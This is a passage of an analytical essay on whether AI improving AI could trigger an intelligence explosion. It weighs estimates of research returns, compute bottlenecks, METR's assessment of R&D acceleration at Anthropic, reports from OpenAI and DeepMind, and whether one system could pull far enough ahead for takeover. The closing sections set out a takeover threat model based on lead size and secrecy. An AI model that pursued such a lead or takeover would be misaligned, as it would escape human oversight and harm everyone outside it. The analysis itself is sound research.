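The initial speed may matter more. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, one frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Suppose this made research ten times faster as soon as AI began doing it, so that the first doubling took about two weeks. With r = 2, the whole series of doublings would fit into seven weeks. Even with r = 0.5, the software would double four times in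 under seven months before progress became slow. A loop that eventually stalls could therefore still produce a dangerous system within the one-year limit.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software quality and research effort have grown. If both have doubled equally often, r is about 1. If software quality has doubled twice as often as research effort, r is about 2.

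*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, was an early attempt to estimate the returns to research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise it as showing that returns might be high enough for explosive growth, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growing number of researchers in them. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought concludes from this kind of evidence in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that progress would more likely than not accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Thomas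 Houlden then used the same type of model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last is entirely above 1.

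Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, averaged these estimates to see how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. They found that the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so that five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today. But in those estimates, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Whitfill and Wu assume that it can at most double the pace, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same average r of about 1.4, the simplest model gives almost two years for the tenfold increase. Neither figure includes a sudden jump at the start.

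Small changes in the data can move r from one side of 1 to the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly AI software is improving, and assumes that total research effort, including chips for experiments, has been roughly tripling every year. Each estimate implies a value of r, equal to the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of three.

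| What the estimate of progress covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, frontier-sized models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All AI software, a 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All AI software, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The loop stalls quickly at the top of this table and speeds up explosively at the bottom. Frontier companies have published little about how much computing power they have used since 2024, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality.

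The studies also have measurement problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas contributed. Most studies measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much it takes to run one. Most also tend to leave out the later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains. This omission would make their estimates of r too low.

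The growing supply of chips introduces an error in the other direction. Computing power and software improved together, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on the extra chips. With a fixed number of chips, r could be lower than it has been. The formula is also largely untested for rapid growth. Economists developed it for industries that grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

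The value of r can also change over time. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* that an AI might go through long periods when improvements are easy and others when they are hard. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress could accelerate for several months while AI uses up improvements like this, then slow down until it learns to improve something else.

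### When AI can do only part of the research

The simplest model begins once AI can do everything, but companies will automate their research in stages. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on LessWrong, automating half the tasks in AI research is roughly equivalent to doubling the staff, and automating 90 per cent is equivalent to having ten times the staff. People still have to do the remaining tenth, so even infinitely fast AI could speed up the work at most tenfold.

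In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the simplest model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

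Efficiency and capability can't substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets a huge number of AI researchers who have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both are above 1. This doesn't require AI to ever be able to do every task, as long as the share left for people shrinks fast enough.

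Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates are above 1. In his simulations, which drew values from the full range of uncertainty, progress kept accelerating 49 per cent of the time. The recent rate of efficiency progress accounted for almost half of the uncertainty. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

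Tadepalli's definition of an explosion has no time limit, so that 49 per cent includes accelerations that take many years and is not the probability of a rapid takeoff. He also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training will hold back research, which would make an explosion less likely.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On their figures, if r is 1, raising the score by one point takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by at least that much.

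Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The most generous estimate is that AI has made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over roughly this period, or about 9 per cent more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. The loop would have reached the threshold if the same 16 points had made research about ten times as productive. It could still cross it, because each point has been adding more than the last.

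### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Automated AI researchers could produce ideas very quickly, but they would still need chips to test them. This limit is called the compute bottleneck. If a company has a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a few hundred large experiments, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

How serious it is depends on how far researchers can replace experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully. Economists describe this with a formula. If K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of labour, and the two have equal weight, then research effort F is:

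F = [½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number σ (sigma) measures how easily chips (K) and researchers (L) can replace each other. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and the company then gets a million times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however many researchers the company adds.

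The threshold is σ = 1. Below it, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if new ideas became easier to find as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

One estimate of σ comes from how four companies responded when chips became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, gave an estimate for σ of 2.58. On this evidence, the bottleneck would not prevent an explosion.

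They then changed one assumption to reflect that useful experiments may have to grow with frontier models, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Instead of computing power, they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford. Chips became cheaper, but frontier models grew so much that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The same 27 observations now gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

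One reasonable assumption removes the bottleneck and another makes it nearly absolute, and the data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate that depends on how it changed. A very different later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

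Much depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. One such improvement would only raise the ceiling, but if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the ceiling would keep rising. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve them.

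Some algorithms may also be of little use without more chips for training. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. If most good ideas are like this, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could keep inventing better algorithms that their company can't use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they already have.

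Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn by attempting problems and having their answers checked. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that those who expect fast progress think AI research will be among the easiest fields to automate this way, because code is easy to check and the experts already work at the companies. Skills that can't be checked quickly, including those that depend on physical experiments, could improve much more slowly.

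AI could also eventually relieve the shortage of chips. Forethought argues that even if software alone can't sustain an explosion, AI that also improves chip technology and chip production might. This would take longer, because a better model can be used almost immediately, while a new chip must first be designed and tested, and often needs a new factory. An explosion that depends on new factories would probably exceed the one-year limit, unless most of that work was done before AI was doing AI research without humans.

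### Three arguments that the loop will stall

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim this unusual needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not provided. He also doubts the claim because good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, a process with many parts can move only as fast as the part that is hardest to speed up, and hardware faces physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

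Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1, so the first of these objections proves less than it seems to. Computer chips are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r was around 5.

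Progress in chips didn't explode, even though engineers use computers to design them, because people still had to do most of the research. Yudkowsky made this point central to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called the key question the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The history of technology shows what researchers achieved with brains that stayed the same, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if each advance also improved the researchers. But this argument works only if AI does nearly all the research, and a high r for chips does not show that r is high for AI.

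The objection about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad's point that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole is much harder to answer. The unautomated tasks that Tadepalli discusses and the experiments that Whitfill and Wu discuss are both examples of such a limit, and the available data do not rule out either.

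Ramez Naam, a writer known for his early forecasts about solar power and batteries, estimated in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research on its own at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's models still need help with research tasks far shorter than those their test scores suggest they could handle alone.

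Naam's estimate looks much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that the loop needs to be a little less than twice as strong. Most of that gap could come from their assumption about how much AI has raised productivity so far. They used a fourfold gain, which they consider an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the same calculation makes the loop about four to seven times too weak, which is close to Naam's range.

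The best reply to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger. A better model adds only a little to total research effort while people do most of the work, but it would add far more if AI did nearly all of it. A loop that is several times too weak in 2026 could therefore cross the threshold within a few years without a conceptual breakthrough. Naam answers that full automation would not remove diminishing returns. He is right, but whether progress sped up or stalled would then depend on r and the supply of chips, and the evidence on both is divided. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

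Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* questions the assumption that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much research. It finds that running more agents solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts more repetition and waste as companies add agents, making progress closer to linear than explosive. If they are right, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher would get much less research done than proportional scaling implies. But the models would also be improving, and experiments on today's agents can't show how well better ones would work together.

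The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, according to the economist Noah Smith's summary in Noahpinion, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

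Rising costs are evidence of diminishing returns, but every model in this debate already includes diminishing returns. A rising price per unit of progress does not by itself show that they are strong enough to push r below 1. On the Epoch index, for example, five more points correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete, so the price of each point would rise even if research were going well enough to sustain the loop. Past spending also paid for human researchers, whose wages do not fall when the software improves, as the cost of an AI researcher does.

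The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, offers a more direct reason to expect acceleration. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that both let AI practise thousands of times on problems whose answers it can check. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work each week as a person.

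Patel's comparison is a good argument against assuming that the easy ideas in AI are nearly gone. Mathematicians had worked on some of those problems for more than a century, and AI still found solutions they had missed. The comparison also suggests that AI could become very good at research quite suddenly.

Checking a proof takes little compute, but a new training method may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Agents looking for a better way to train frontier models would have to wait for those runs, unless they could learn enough from small experiments.

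## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

AI companies now use their own models so heavily in research that outsiders have begun to measure the effect. The most thorough measurement suggests that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Most of the best evidence behind that figure is not public, and figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest a smaller effect.

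### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the non-profit evaluator published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and counts of the code teams wrote. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

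METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from different tests because any single test stops being informative once models can answer nearly all of it. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company can use a model for research months before releasing it, so public scores lag behind the actual pace of progress.

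METR also made an overall judgement from everything its staff saw. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace would have risen by about 20 per cent without AI, and AI multiplied that higher pace by about 1.7.

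So far AI has mostly helped people do research rather than replacing them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

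### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate the returns to research, r. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions but could not reveal the redacted information. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should.

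Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Speeding up other companies is a reasonable concern, but outsiders can't tell whether any particular redaction was made for that reason or to protect Anthropic's business.

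Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, gave less detail in its public version, which described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. One of the company's models crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was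 low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further limits on METR's independence. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

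### METR's doubts about its own estimate

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look too steep.

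METR gave other reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. But METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently increased again and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become. Models are also close to full marks on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

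The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no later acceleration, but this version includes faster growth after the jump.

METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is its most important finding for an intelligence explosion, but also one of its least certain. The evaluators changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave them more detail, and said they were not confident in their final conclusion.

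### Why staff estimates count for little

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had voted with emoji, presumably without much thought, and making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

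Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what survey question had produced a reported fourfold productivity gain and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR criticised the small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

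People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. METR ran a controlled trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may well still overestimate how much AI helps them.

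METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and a larger group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new data were unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. The trial also could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

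OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was how much they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. They said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. In the previous section's formula for research effort, with σ set to 1 and equal weight on chips and people, those losses would reduce research effort by 16 and 23 per cent, which would mean the agents make research 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This is a rough calculation from a hypothetical question, but the result is far below 12.

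### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic about what its agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in the series, announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. But high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

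The November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

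A common way to summarise such results is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes at a given success rate. On METR's standard tests, the horizon at 80 per cent success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. It is much shorter on real work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that it is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google.

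The 16-minute and 46 per cent figures describe the same kind of work at OpenAI. An agent can succeed at nearly half of the jobs that take a few hours and still fail at one in five of those that take about 15 minutes. A researcher who can check the results quickly will gain a lot from such an agent, but nobody could leave it in charge of a long project.

Naam finds that forecasts from the capability index overestimate OpenAI's real horizon 33-fold. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of about threefold, probably because test tasks need a clear right answer, while real requests may be vague or depend on things the agent has not seen.

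Most ideas at OpenAI also still come from people. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training, however, said they had developed ideas together with an agent. One researcher expected to be better than AI at picking promising ideas for now, but had no confidence that this would last.

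Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

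Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a company might need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains even though progress wasn't accelerating. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The October statement is better evidence, since it came with measurements.

### From lines of code to progress

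Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher produces, if each line of code is worth as much as before. This result held in all the economic models he used. He labels it as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

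A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to C^a × W^(1 − a), where C is the amount of useful code, W is all other work, and a is how much the code matters. The table shows how much output rises if researchers merge eight times as much code but do the same amount of other work.

| How much code matters | All the code is as useful as before | Only a quarter of it is |
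|---|---|---|
| a = ½ | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| a = ¼ | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader considered what would happen if code were worthless without that other work. If the other work used to take half of a researcher's time, useful code could at most double, however fast the agents wrote it, and most of the new code in an eightfold increase would be surplus. Another reader's experience at work suggests the same, since AI lets their team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

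When AI makes each researcher more productive, the company's total research effort rises by less, because experiments also need chips. Under the same formula, 2.8 times as much labour with no extra chips would raise total effort 1.7-fold if σ is 1 and 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5. So a company's staff could feel 12 times as productive and write eight times as much code while AI makes its models improve only 1.7 times as fast.

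The effect would be larger if AI could also choose better experiments, because researchers would then learn more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), which has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment. For each task, they compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

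The OpenAI researchers who thought they were still better at picking ideas may be right despite this result. *TasteVal* gives the model a question and measures how efficiently it finds an answer, while researchers at a company must also decide which questions are worth asking, and may not learn for months whether they chose well. The result still weakens the argument that a shortage of chips will hold AI back, but eight tasks can't show how well it would carry over to a frontier training run, where a single experiment may need thousands of chips.

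### A one-time gain or the start of a loop?

A doubling in the pace of AI research could be the first stage of an intelligence explosion, or a one-time increase after which the pace holds steady. A graph of the past year would look much the same in both cases.

Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, but this may have been a one-time gain from reasoning models rather than an effect of coding agents. Progress at the frontier had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because they were not yet good enough. In November 2026, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speedup might be the same change arriving a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, about twofold, by learning to train models to reason on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Have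 AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that reasoning models had driven the earlier acceleration, which appeared in three of the four measures it examined.

OpenAI's recent progress fits this explanation. On its internal version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17 per cent faster, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents all day. If agents were the main cause of Anthropic's doubling, they should have had a similar effect at OpenAI. The effect may be delayed, though, because OpenAI's use of agents grew enormously only after May, and a new training method takes months to show up in a finished model.

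METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026 is evidence for a loop, because its staff saw internal data that other people haven't. But METR also thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. If the index has risen along a straight line since then, those causes must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence, and the public can't check whether it happened.

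Measuring whether Anthropic's pace rises again could help tell the two explanations apart. Its index has recently been gaining about 29 points a year. If the speedup was a single change, the index should gain about 29 more over the next year. If the pace gradually doubles again over that year, the index should gain about 42. After six months the two paths would differ by less than three points, which is too little to distinguish them because different versions of Anthropic's models finished at the same time can differ by more than one and a half points. After twelve months the gap would be 13 points.

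METR or another outside group would therefore need to repeat the assessment in late 2027, with unreleased models and harder tests scored on the same scale. It would also have to allow for Anthropic's delayed training run and any change in the growth of compute and staff. If the pace had doubled again without faster growth in compute or staff, a late switch to reasoning models could not explain the second doubling.

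## Would one system pull far ahead of the others?

The takeover scenario requires a lead so large that no rival system can resist. In late 2026 the top companies are probably no more than a few months apart, which gives the leader little advantage at the present pace of progress. That lead could grow if models do more and more of the research, because the company with the best models would also have the best researchers. A lead of a few months would also matter far more if AI began to improve many times faster, provided the leader could stop its rivals from copying its advances.

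### Hanson's case against a single leader

Hanson has long argued that a project can't outgrow the world unless it innovates faster than everyone else combined. He sees no reason to expect that, since others are also innovating as fast as they can and better tools help them too. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research on innovation that supports his view that most progress comes from many small improvements. A project that makes one of the rare bigger improvements may get ahead for a while, but others are more likely to find most of the small ones it still needs.

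Hanson also expects competitors to copy each other. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he listed what determines how far the leader gets ahead. Leads grow when each win makes the next one easier, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards, and when they buy from one another. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had become easier to copy.

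A project could try to avoid leaks by cutting itself off, but Hanson calls this a dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency. Technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it helps trading groups even more. A frontier AI company buys its chips and most of its electricity from others, and it needs customers or investors to pay for them.

Hanson's third argument is that AI systems will specialise and divide up their work, for reasons similar to those that limit the size of firms. *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx's prediction that a single monopolist would end up running each industry. Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice to "make or buy". A firm makes a thing itself if the work needs close coordination with its other decisions, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise buying is usually cheaper, so firms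 stay smaller than Marx expected. Hanson also quotes two critics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that a system trained to do a whole job usually beats one that people assemble from parts. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, adds that services needing similar abilities would probably be more efficient if combined.

The critics have been more accurate so far, since general models now do many jobs that once had their own software, but Hanson has been more accurate about copying. Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to have great trouble using each other's knowledge, but most frontier models now use the same basic design, and developers learn a lot from their rivals. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if its companies could not learn from American ones.

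### How far ahead is far enough?

The smaller a project is at the start, the larger the lead it needs to take over. Members of Katja Grace's reading group discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget, which might need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another member thought the requirement was too strict, because a project could steal what others produce or defeat only the armies that mattered.

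Frontier companies have since become far larger than that imaginary team. A company that spends 40 billion dollars a year, the figure *AI 2027* forecast for computing alone in 2026, would still need a 250-fold gain to reach the same output, and governments would probably notice before it got there. Christiano thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start taking other people's assets.

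Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual delay between the first project to succeed and the next. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either could happen.

For evidence on delays, he looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country was behind by roughly 49 months (the gap between the American and Soviet atomic bombs), 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasted a year, followers with delays like these would have started before it ended in three of the six cases, but none would have if it lasted two weeks.

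Ideas also used to spread much more slowly. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed it. Bostrom thought an AI project might be able to slow the spread of its ideas again. A follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to learn from it. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. But some of the leader's knowledge would escape anyway, because rivals who see that something works know it is worth trying.

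### What faster growth does to a lead

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If ability doubles every six months, three months is half a doubling, so the leader's system is 2^½, or about 1.4, times as good. If ability doubles every two weeks, three months is about six and a half doublings, so the leader's system is 2^6.5, or about 90, times as good. In general, the ratio is 2^(L/T), where L is the lead and T is the doubling time.

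| Lead in time | Ability doubles every six months | Ability doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | About 90 times |
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 2 times |
| 1 week | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |

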